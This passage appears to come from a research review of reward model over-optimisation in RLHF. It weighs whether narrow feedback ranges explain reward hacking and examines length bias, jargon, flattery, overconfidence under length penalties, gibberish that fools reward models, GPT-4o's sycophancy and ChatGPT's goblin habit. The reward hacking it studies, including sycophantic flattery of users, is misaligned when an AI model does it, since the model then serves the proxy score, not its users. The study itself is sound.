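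The smooth curves also do not rule out a boundary beyond which the reward model fails. Each prompt and each feature could have its own boundary, and averaging over many prompts would turn abrupt changes into a gradual decline. The results are strong evidence that optimising a learned reward eventually lowers the score given by a separate judge, but they give little indication of how much of that decline comes from a narrow range of feedback.

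### Where a component reward stops tracking quality

Gao and colleagues' curves peak at a particular amount of KL divergence. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked instead for the reward value above which increases stop helping, which they call the *proxy point*.

The policy, a version of GPT-2, wrote the next line of everyday conversations and received two rewards. One was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply matches the wording and phrasing of a human one. The other was an intent score, which measures whether the reply serves the same purpose as the human one, such as asking a question or giving information. The judge was an average of six other measures, three of overlap with the human reply and three of the variety and length of the text.

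To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time, with five runs for each, and plotted the judge's score against the reward. For both rewards, the score rose and then fell. Because the rewards also affected each other, the researchers fitted a surface that predicted the judge's score from both rewards and located its highest point. This gave proxy points of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the values they found by considering each reward separately.

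The surface was a tenth-degree polynomial, which can take extreme values where there are few observations, so Moskovitz and colleagues excluded regions with little data before looking for the highest point. Otherwise, their own analysis might have had a range failure, with the surface peaking at a combination of rewards that no policy had come near.

They then trained policies to reach the proxy points without going past them. Each reward has an adjustable weight, which rises while the average reward is below its proxy point and falls while it is above. In the most successful version, the weight can become negative, so training pushes an excessive reward back down. Apart from meeting these targets, the policy is trained to stay close to the original model.

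This version outperformed ordinary training with fixed weights, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results, as did using proxy points that ignored the interaction between the rewards. The researchers used ten preliminary runs to find the proxy points and the same number to choose the weights for ordinary training, so the constrained method's advantage did not come simply from extra tuning.

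The experiment shows that a reward can be useful up to some value and harmful beyond it, but a narrow range of comparisons cannot have caused the harm. METEOR is a fixed formula, and the intent score comes from a classifier that was not trained on comparisons. Moskovitz and colleagues also chose the judge so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, not to imitate human preferences. The fall in the judge's score therefore comes partly from the design, and it cannot show how often such falls occur.

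Limiting the reward also leaves much of the policy's behaviour free, because very different responses can earn the same reward. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, another group, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), tried the constrained method with a learned proxy. The proxy reward stayed near its limit, but the gold reward kept changing. The group set out to limit the policy to the kinds of response in the reward model's data.

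### Responses outside the reward model's data

Dai and colleagues trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. Finally, they used each proxy to train a policy with 7 billion parameters.

To recognise unfamiliar responses, the researchers gave the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in the responses it learned from. A token is *supported* if the data could contain it at that point in the response. In theory this means any token with a probability above zero, but predicted probabilities are rarely exactly zero, so they set the threshold at 0.0001. A response is supported if all its tokens are.

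They tested this classification on responses that a policy wrote during ordinary reinforcement learning. They paired each response with one that the original policy wrote to the same prompt, then checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same response. In three training runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76, 72 and 75 per cent of pairs with supported responses, but only 58, 62 and 59 per cent of pairs with unsupported responses. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

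This is more direct evidence than a falling gold score, because it connects the errors to responses that differ from the training data. But selection could also explain the errors. Unsupported responses are more common late in training, when training has already selected for mistakes that raise the proxy reward, so even familiar responses might be harder to judge at that stage. Comparing supported and unsupported responses with similar proxy rewards, from the same point in training, would help separate the effects of selection and unfamiliarity.

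Length may also play a part, because a longer response has more chances to include an unsupported token. If 1 per cent of tokens fell below the threshold at random, a 100-token response would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 300-token response a 95 per cent chance. The classification could therefore partly reflect length, even if the individual tokens in longer responses are no more unusual than those in shorter ones.

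#### Training within the supported region

Dai and colleagues' training method, *behaviour-supported policy optimisation* (BSPO), teaches the policy to avoid unsupported tokens. In PPO, a separate network, the critic, estimates how much reward a partly written response will eventually receive. BSPO trains the critic to give a very low value, −15 in the main experiments, as soon as a response contains an unsupported token. The policy still learns from the usual reward which supported tokens to choose.

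Dai and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this method improves steadily until it reaches the supported policy with the highest proxy reward. That policy may still have low true utility, because the reward model can be wrong about supported responses too. They note that the method assumes a well-trained reward model.

The gold score kept rising under BSPO with all three proxy sizes, whereas most of the other methods over-optimised. The number of unsupported tokens stayed low under BSPO but rose sharply under other methods when they began to fail. Responses under ordinary PPO approached the maximum length the system allowed. BSPO kept them shorter, although no part of the method deals with length.

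The comparison with the KL penalty tests whether BSPO prevented the decline merely by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. BSPO kept improving the gold score at larger KL divergences than those at which policies with a KL penalty had begun to deteriorate. The direction in which the policy moved therefore mattered as well as the distance. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

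Making unfamiliar responses rarer prevented the failure, which supports the idea that they cause much of it. The experiments do not show that the range of any single feature is responsible. A token can be common in the data even if raters never made the comparison that matters. In the earlier essay example, words of praise are supported by the data, so BSPO would leave the reward for them unchanged, even though no pair shows whether raters like them.

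If every answer in the data ends by 300 words, BSPO may still treat a 2,000-word answer as supported. The second output should learn to predict an ending by 300 words, and a longer answer may soon contain an unsupported token. But this output is a fitted model that has no data on what comes after 300 words. If it gives ordinary words a probability above 0.0001 there, BSPO will treat the long answer as supported. The researchers found that thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, while a threshold ten times higher or lower than that range slowed improvement.

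### Varying coverage with a fixed number of comparisons

A researcher with a gold model could test the effect of range directly by training two reward models on the same number of comparisons, one with answers of 50 to 300 words and the other with answers of 50 to 2,000 words. Both would use the same prompts, architecture and gold model. If optimisation against the narrow model led to long answers with low gold scores, and optimisation against the wide model did not, range would be the likely cause.

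None of the language-model experiments above varies the coverage of the feedback while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, while Dai and colleagues restricted the policy after training the reward model. Reddy and colleagues varied coverage with equal numbers of labels, but they used a navigation task and did not use comparisons.

With repeated rounds of feedback, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses in each round and train a new reward model, so the range of comparisons can move with the policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that k equal rounds over a total distance d would raise the final gold score by γd ln k compared with one round, if α and γ stay the same across rounds and the distances add up. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the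 gain of one. This was a calculation, not an experiment, and it does not separate the effect of new coverage from that of extra data.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests such rounds with a gold model. It compares reward models trained on all the comparisons so far, on only the latest set, and on equal samples from every set. With equal samples, the gap between proxy and gold rewards closed at an intermediate rate. Using all the comparisons changes their number as well as their variety, so this result does not isolate the effect of coverage. The study also compares samples that cover every prompt with random ones, but covering more prompts is different from covering more of a feature's range within each prompt. Neither this study nor the other 2025 and 2026 experiments described above tested the effect of such coverage directly with language models, though other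 researchers may have done so.

### Whether the gold model is right about extreme responses

The direct test would also need a gold model that is reliable at 2,000 words. Most gold models were themselves trained on comparisons, so their scores may be wrong for the same responses as the proxy's. Suppose human raters prefer answers of 300 words, with peaked utility as before, but the gold model puts the peak at 1,000 words. It adds half a point for every 100 words up to 1,000, then subtracts half a point for every further 100. The increase is correct up to 300 words, but from 300 to 1,000 people would find the answers getting worse. For them, an answer of 2,000 words is 8.5 points worse than one of 300, but the gold model scores it only 1.5 points lower.

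If the gold model's score never falls, the experiment misses the reward hacking. This can happen when the proxy and gold models both favour longer answers, so that their agreement looks like success. It is most likely when the two models learned from similar data. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training with human feedback, describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half. One model provided the reward, and both scored the policy. Such a test can reveal errors specific to one half of the data, but a random split leaves both halves with much the same range of feedback.

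Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, saying that their method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The method also omits any difference between the labels and what people want. If raters mistakenly favour long answers, a gold model that reproduces their choices perfectly will also score long answers too highly.

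The gold model can also err in the other direction. It might give a good answer a low score because of the answer's unusual style, and a falling gold score would then exaggerate the damage. The lower bound therefore holds for the general pattern that Gao and colleagues describe, not for every response. When the proxy and gold models disagree about an extreme response, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

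Formulas can have this problem too. One of the six measures in Moskovitz and colleagues' judge directly rewards long replies, so it can keep improving after a reply has become too long for a human reader, even if the other five measures decline.

A judge with different training can reduce the risk of shared errors. Dai and colleagues trained a new reward model directly on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to compare the resulting policies. They converted GPT-4o's choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The original policy was rated 1,178.

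| Training method | Elo rating after 79 steps | Elo rating after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| PPO with the lowest score from several reward models | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | 1,225 | 1,254 |

The reward rose throughout training with all three methods, but only BSPO also improved in GPT-4o's judgement between the two measurements. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the final BSPO policy to the original in 62 per cent of cases, against 47 per cent for the final PPO policy. These results agree with the earlier ones, which makes it less likely that the earlier results came only from a fault in the 8-billion-parameter gold model. GPT-4o's judgement is still not a substitute for human judgement, because language models may also favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues warned about their own simulated judges. To check a gold model in the untested region,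 researchers would need people to compare responses from that region, including some that the gold model scores highly and some that it scores poorly.

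## Evidence from real reward models and language models

Three measurements would show whether a narrow range of feedback caused a failure in a real system:

1. how much of the feature the compared responses contained
2. how much of it the optimised policy's responses contain
3. how people judge responses that lie beyond the comparison range.

If a narrow range of feedback caused the reward hacking, the policy's responses lie outside that range, the reward model scores them highly, and people prefer responses from inside it. If the responses stay inside the range, the cause is probably the labels, a correlation within the data or the form of the reward model. If they go outside it and people like them, the reward model extrapolated correctly. Researchers also need human judgements from inside the range, because if people reject the reward model's choices there too, the reward model was already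 failing before it had to extrapolate.

All this assumes that researchers know which feature to measure. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even in their best result, fewer than half of the proposed features changed the score as predicted both when added and when removed.

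### Length as early evidence

Early work looked for a correlation between response length and reward. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong one among 4,000 responses from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, scored by a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The responses people compare to train a reward model usually come from models at this stage, so most of the 4,000 were probably similar in length to those in the training data, and the correlation is weak evidence about how the reward model scores very long answers. Some of the longer responses may also have deserved their higher scores.

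Singhal and colleagues went further and trained a policy, but they published only the average lengths of its answers and of the comparison data, and they used simulated judges instead of people.

The training algorithm can also make a policy's answers longer, even if every reward is correct. Many developers now use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. It then spreads the resulting advantage equally over the response's tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that this lengthens a model's outputs, and that training on incorrect responses contributes significantly to the effect.

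### Controlled pairs and human judgements

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and asked GPT-4o to rewrite an answer to each with more of the feature, then to rewrite the result with less of it. They compared the two rewrites so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these needed specialist knowledge.

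Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the longer answer higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. They scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9 per cent. If the models' choices about jargon were unrelated to people's, those rates would produce disagreement in about 49 per cent of pairs. The actual figure was above 50 per cent, so the models' scores did not help predict which jargon-filled answers people would like. Disagreement was also above 50 per cent for vagueness. It was only about 15 per cent for lists, because people preferred them nearly as often as the reward models did.

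The researchers also tested three language models as judges, including GPT-4o, which Dai and colleagues had used to check their gold model. These judges chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about 50 per cent. The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, so they are poor substitutes for human judgement on the features a policy might exaggerate.

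#### The link to the training data

To look for a source of these errors, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. Raters chose the response with a list in 65.5 per cent of pairs where only one response had a list, and the response with jargon in 54.4 per cent of pairs where only one had jargon. A reward model could learn from such imbalances to treat the feature itself as a sign of quality. In the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

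However, the size of the imbalance does not predict the size of the error. The imbalance was larger for lists, where the reward models agreed with people, than for jargon, where they did not. One possible explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, while the controlled pairs add jargon without expertise. If so, the raters may have judged the original answers correctly, and the reward models may have rewarded the jargon instead of the expertise.

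#### Moderate or extreme values

These pairs test moderate amounts of each feature. GPT-4o was told not to be over the top when adding agreement, and was simply told to write a longer answer when adding length. In one example, a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, which is very unlikely to fall outside the range of lengths in a large comparison dataset. The study also does not optimise a policy, so it provides human judgements but not the second measurement.

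The training data may still contain few answers that are longer without being more informative, just as the earlier example had no answers with extra words but no extra source. The rewrites do not cleanly isolate such answers, because the longer sentence about exercise also adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day and a technical reference to cortisol. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics instead, because an answer can become longer while staying correct. In that paper, a reward model has a length bias if verbosity alone leads it to score a wrong answer above a right one.

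#### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original label. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature and continued training the reward models on them. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

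| Feature | How often the altered response scored higher | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

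Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but the improvement was clear only for jargon and vagueness. The reward models gave the longer answer the higher score less often, but they did not clearly agree more with people about which answers were better. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed even though the preference for vague answers fell by 30 points, which shows that ordinary accuracy tests can miss this kind of error.

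The improvement does not show whether missing coverage caused the errors. In every new pair, the losing response has the feature, so training on the pairs both adds coverage and teaches the model to penalize the feature. This would lower the score for jargon whether the original problem was missing comparisons, biased raters or a misleading correlation. To separate these causes, the researchers would have to add pairs in which the feature varies and people decide the winner.

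### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained policies with a correction for response length and measured features other than length. They used GRPO to optimise a 3-billion-parameter language model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and trained four policies at each setting. Each policy then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 trivia questions. It answered the trivia questions in its own words and stated how likely each answer was to be correct.

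| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia answers correct | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but the policy became less accurate and more confident on open questions. Training without a penalty did not reduce accuracy or raise confidence on these questions, so reinforcement learning alone was not responsible. The size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain. With the 8-point penalty, the 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29 to 52 per cent, compared with 53 to 58 per cent without a penalty.

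Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 percentage points without a penalty to 43 points with the strongest penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent.

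Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their account, a reward model treats several features as signs of quality, and penalising one leads the policy to exploit another. Short answers leave less room for hedging, and other studies have found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how much reward the policy gained from sounding confident. At the strongest setting, the penalty also took 16 points from a 200-token answer, and such heavy pressure for brevity might have harmed accuracy in some other way.

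Not every feature correlated with length changed under the length penalty. The penalised policies did not change their answers significantly more often when a user challenged them. A length penalty might be expected to increase sycophancy, because sycophantic responses were shorter in a separate analysis. Across 14,375 responses from eight language models, those that sided with a person whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not.

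The experiment can't show a failure beyond the range of lengths, because the system stopped every training response at 256 tokens and the penalty pushed lengths down. Average confidence rose only slightly. The measurements cover the policy's answers but not the length or confidence of the responses in the reward model's training comparisons. The results are consistent with short, confident answers having been rare in those comparisons, but also with raters having compared many of them and liked their tone.

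#### Why the policy's own responses matter

The study also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a correction to a reward model has worked. The proof changes the reference policy but not the test responses, their true rewards, the reward model or the correction, so every score calculated from the test set stays the same. Yet the correction raises true reward without affecting other unwanted features under one reference policy, while under another it lowers true reward and changes those features. The second measurement is necessary because a developer has to examine the optimised policy's responses to distinguish these cases.

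Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models. Across a set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the models ended with a negative correlation, and in three of those four it was stronger than the original correlation. Best-of-n selects among answers to a single prompt, so its choices depend on these within-prompt correlations rather than the overall one.

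### Gibberish with high scores

The reward model in the length-penalty experiment had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that this model also gives very high scores to meaningless text. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to maximise the score, and automatically converted its output into something other than ordinary language before the reward model scored it. The training used only the scores and had no KL penalty.

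On 100 test prompts, GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average, while gibberish produced by two versions of the search averaged 33.6 and 43.8. With the first version, 97.6 per cent of the gibberish responses scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and with the second all 800 did. A second reward model, built on a different language model, failed in the same way.

Nobody would prefer this text to a coherent answer, and raters who compare ordinary responses are very unlikely to have seen anything like it. The researchers did not examine the reward model's training data, but text this strange almost certainly belongs to the untested region.

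Unfamiliar text did not generally score highly. Random strings averaged −3.4, and in the more successful version of the search the output averaged −18.2 before training. The untested region therefore contains many low scores and some very high ones, and optimisation finds the high ones. In the opening case the reward rises steadily with length, but here it did not. When the researchers shortened the gibberish from the other version, its average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048, a jump that a straight line through the scores of shorter strings would not have predicted.

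An ordinary policy would probably not reach such text, because a KL penalty strongly discourages extremely improbable responses. The highest-scoring version scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. With β at 0.1, the exponential tilt would multiply its odds by about e^263, but a random string of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has a probability of about e^−24,000. This comparison is rough because the discovered strings contain many repetitions, which makes them less improbable than random ones.

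#### Less extreme alterations

Other tests use text closer to what a policy might write. Lamparth and colleagues describe another group's independent audit of the same reward model, which tested small changes to responses that left their length unchanged. Ten of the 17 changes raised the reward even though a language-model judge preferred the responses without them. One of these put three spaces between words, and another added an invented quotation from a named official. These two errors may have different causes. Raters have probably never compared responses that differ only in triple spacing, so the data may not determine how it should affect the reward. They could easily have seen invented quotations and failed to recognise them as false, in which case the labels would be wrong.

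Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, attribute this kind of failure partly to the limited variety of altered responses in preference data. They trained reward models on two sets of comparisons about helpful and harmless behaviour, then tested them on responses altered with extra words, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. Each of the four changes could make a reward model rank a pair wrongly. They then used the reward model's own scores to generate more responses that it misjudged. Adding corrected comparisons, based on about 5 per cent of the training pairs, made the model more robust.

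This supports the importance of coverage, because the new comparisons used responses unlike the original ones. But the researchers chose them because the reward model was wrong about them, and such examples would also help to correct a misleading correlation. The repetitions and misspellings mostly concern harmful words, so the tests show whether a reward model still recognises harmful content when the wording changes. The tests do not vary one feature from moderate to extreme values.

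### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

A narrow range of feedback could have produced GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users might have rated only replies with modest amounts of warmth and praise, and training might then have pushed the model to use more than they would like. But OpenAI's explanations suggest other causes. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is a problem with what the feedback measures, because a user may sincerely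 approve of a flattering reply that does them no good.

The second explanation is how the company combined its rewards. According to the post, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes weakened the primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Changing the weights in this way can make the total reward favor flattery without any extrapolation. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 point for each unit of flattery and the feedback reward adds 2. If the feedback reward has weight w in a weighted average of the two, each unit of flattery changes the total by 3w − 1 points. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.4 then turns a loss of 0.4 points per unit into a gain of 0.2.

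The tests before release provide some evidence against a narrow range of feedback as the cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem and that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company launched it because A/B test results were positive. In these tests, some users received the new model and others the old one. Those with the new model were reacting to its own replies, including any more flattering than the earlier feedback had covered, and on the whole they approved. If the reward had simply extrapolated beyond what users liked, they should have reacted worse.

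That evidence is inconclusive because an average can hide strong objections to the most extreme replies, and flattery may become annoying only after many conversations. OpenAI has not published how much flattery the rated replies contained, how much the updated model produced, or how the different rewards were weighted. Its account supports changed incentives and a poor short-term standard as causes, but without those figures nobody outside the company can rule out that gaps in the feedback also contributed.

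#### A habit with a clearer cause

OpenAI later traced a different habit to a specific reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward used to train that personality scored answers with creature words above otherwise similar answers without them. This comparison isolates the effect of the words, as a controlled pair does. The reward mis-scored fairly ordinary answers, so the error did not depend on extreme values.

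The case also shows that judgements of single answers cannot capture the effect of repetition. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. Users noticed the habit because it recurred across many answers. A rater who sees two answers to one prompt may reasonably prefer the one with the joke, and widening the range of jokes within an answer would not reveal how tiresome the same joke becomes over many conversations.

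### Which explanation fits each case

Only the gibberish clearly comes from a region without comparisons, and it does not result from extending the range of one familiar feature. A misleading correlation within the range fits the controlled pairs better, although unusual combinations of features may contribute. The other cases either fit a different cause or lack the measurements needed to choose one.

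| Observation | Evidence about the range | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises with length in *Loose lips sink ships* | Responses came from an unoptimised model | Correlation within the range, some of it possibly justified |
| High scores for fluff and jargon in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues | Moderate rewrites, with human judgements but no optimised policy | Correlation within the range |
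| Overconfidence under the length penalty of Lamparth and colleagues | Policy outputs measured, comparisons not | Undetermined |
| High scores for the gibberish of Zhang and colleagues | Text almost certainly absent from the comparisons | Missing coverage, but not of a single feature's range |
| Invented quotations in the independent audit | No data on how often raters saw them | Undetermined, with rater error plausible |
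| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Users approved in A/B tests, but no distributions are public | Undetermined, with short-term approval and changed reward weights plausible |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Reward favoured creature words in otherwise similar answers | Faulty reward within the range |

The missing measurements would not take much work for some of these reward models. The comparisons used to train the four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested are public, so a researcher could measure the lengths of all the compared answers, optimise a policy against one of the models, and ask people to judge any of the policy's answers that are longer than nearly all of those in the data.

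## What remedies reveal about the cause

Remedies can also serve as tests. If a reward model fails because its comparisons stop at 300 words, comparisons of longer answers should correct it, and a policy that stays below 300 words should do no harm. But other causes predict some of the same results. In the opening case, the predictions are:

| Cause of the failure | Same raters compare long answers | New pairs inside the range separate length from content | Policy stays inside the range |
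|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons of long answers | Corrects the reward | Little effect | Prevents the harm |
| Length stands in for information in the data | Helps if some long answers are uninformative | Corrects the reward | Reduces the harm |
| Raters favour length | Keeps or increases the error | Keeps the error | Reduces the harm |
| Reward model cannot represent a peak | Moves the error to other lengths | Little effect | Prevents the harm if the model is accurate inside the range |

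Keeping the policy inside the range of the feedback helps in every row of the table, so if it works, that is only weak evidence about the cause. The evidence that the feedback's range was too narrow would be stronger if the failure disappeared when raters compared long answers but persisted when they instead made the same number of extra comparisons inside the original range.

### Sampling the whole range in advance

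The most direct way to close a gap is to sample each feature from its lowest possible value to its highest. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this for simulated control problems, such as setting pandemic lockdown rules or giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. Its method, EARS, learns a reward before any policy has run. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first choose a few important features, such as the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the rules. They also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature could reach in one episode. If strictness runs from 0 to 4 and an episode has 192 steps, its total runs from 0 to 768.

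EARS then draws a random value for each feature from that feature's whole range. The result is an *imagined trajectory*, a summary of an episode that nobody has observed and that may be physically impossible. EARS generates many of these, considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, and collects a preference for the pair whose order is most uncertain. Finally, it fits a weight to each feature.

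The researchers used a rank correlation to compare how the learned reward and the true one ordered 500 real trajectories. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In one set of tests, a language model labelled the imagined pairs using a written description of the goals. With these labels, EARS reached a correlation of 0.85 on one version of the insulin task, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. On another version, the figures were 0.89 and 0.79. EARS did worse than direct writing on one version of a traffic task.

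Wide sampling did not guarantee a good reward. When the researchers drew values for the simulator's raw variables instead of the chosen features, the correlation in the insulin task fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one objective and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. They explain that many raw variables are unrelated to the goals, so the search for uncertain pairs uses comparisons on irrelevant differences. The form of the reward also changed, because a function that is linear in the chosen features need not be linear in the raw variables.

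These results show that comparisons across whole ranges can produce a good reward, but not that the width of the ranges was responsible. The researchers never narrowed the ranges while keeping the features and number of comparisons fixed. EARS matched or outperformed methods that learned from real trajectories, but those methods used neural networks, while EARS used a linear reward. The researchers also did not train a policy on the learned rewards, because training was expensive, so the experiment does not measure reward hacking.

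### Whether raters can judge the extremes

Comparisons from a new region help only if their labels are right. In another set of EARS tests, the labels were meant to come from the true reward, but that reward applies only to real steps in the simulator, not to imagined trajectories. The researchers therefore fitted a function to the true ranking of the 500 real trajectories and used it to label the imagined ones. When an imagined trajectory is unlike any of those 500, the fitted function is extrapolating too, as a gold model does when it learns from short answers and then scores 2,000-word ones.

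People have not yet tried the task, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could reason sensibly about trajectories that cannot occur. ReQueST's unrealistic images had already proved hard to interpret. A rater cannot judge text from a list of feature values, so somebody has to write the 2,000-word answer and the rater has to read it.

Inattentive raters could easily spoil such comparisons. Under peaked utility, a 2,000-word answer is 8.5 points worse than a 300-word one, so a careful rater would choose the short answer about 9,998 times in 10,000. If raters skim and choose the long answer 40 per cent of the time because it looks thorough, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, which is about a twentieth of the true gap. If they choose it 60 per cent of the time, the fitted reward is higher for the long answer. In both cases the reward is wrong even though the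 comparisons cover the whole range.

When careful raters nearly all agree, as they do at the extremes of length, their labels identify the better answer but give little information about how much better it is. The labels also don't show where between 300 and 2,000 words the decline begins. To find that point, a developer would need comparisons at several lengths in between.

### Following the policy as it moves

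A developer can avoid guessing which extremes matter by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for repeated rounds of DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the policy.

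The analysis measures coverage by a number C. In every direction of feature space, the variance of the features under the target policy is at most C times their variance under the policy that supplies the comparisons. A large C means that some feature varies under the target policy but hardly varies in the data, as with praise earlier. Let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters and R a limit on the size of those parameters. If constants and minor factors are left out, the number of comparisons needed is

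- at least C/ε² when they all come from the starting policy
- about the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε) when they come from the current policy.

With C at one million, R at 10 and ε at 0.01, this comes to 10 billion comparisons from the starting policy but only about 7 million from the policy as it is updated. Each round improves the policy, which improves the coverage of the next round's data. But the guarantee still requires roughly C comparisons in a round, so collecting new data cannot begin to help if the starting policy almost never writes the responses that matter.

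Kim and colleagues also describe how to remove this dependence on C. Half of each round's responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that the comparisons are informative in every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough. Like EARS, this method uses deliberately spread-out responses in place of whatever a policy produces.

The theory explains why comparisons of rarely varying features are so valuable, but it does not cover the opening case. Like the guarantee of Li and colleagues, it assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, and it defines C accordingly. In the earlier bell-curve example with β at 0.1, optimisation raised the average answer length from 200 to 325 words without changing the spread of lengths. C is therefore 1, which indicates no shortage of coverage, although 69 per cent of the answers now exceed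 300 words. New comparisons would still help, because raters would see 325-word answers and could object to them, but the theorem does not measure that benefit.

The judge's accuracy also matters. Kim and colleagues assume that the judge labels pairs according to the true reward, and they note that otherwise the policy's learned preferences converge to the judge's. If raters favour length, repeated rounds would more efficiently teach the policy to write at length.

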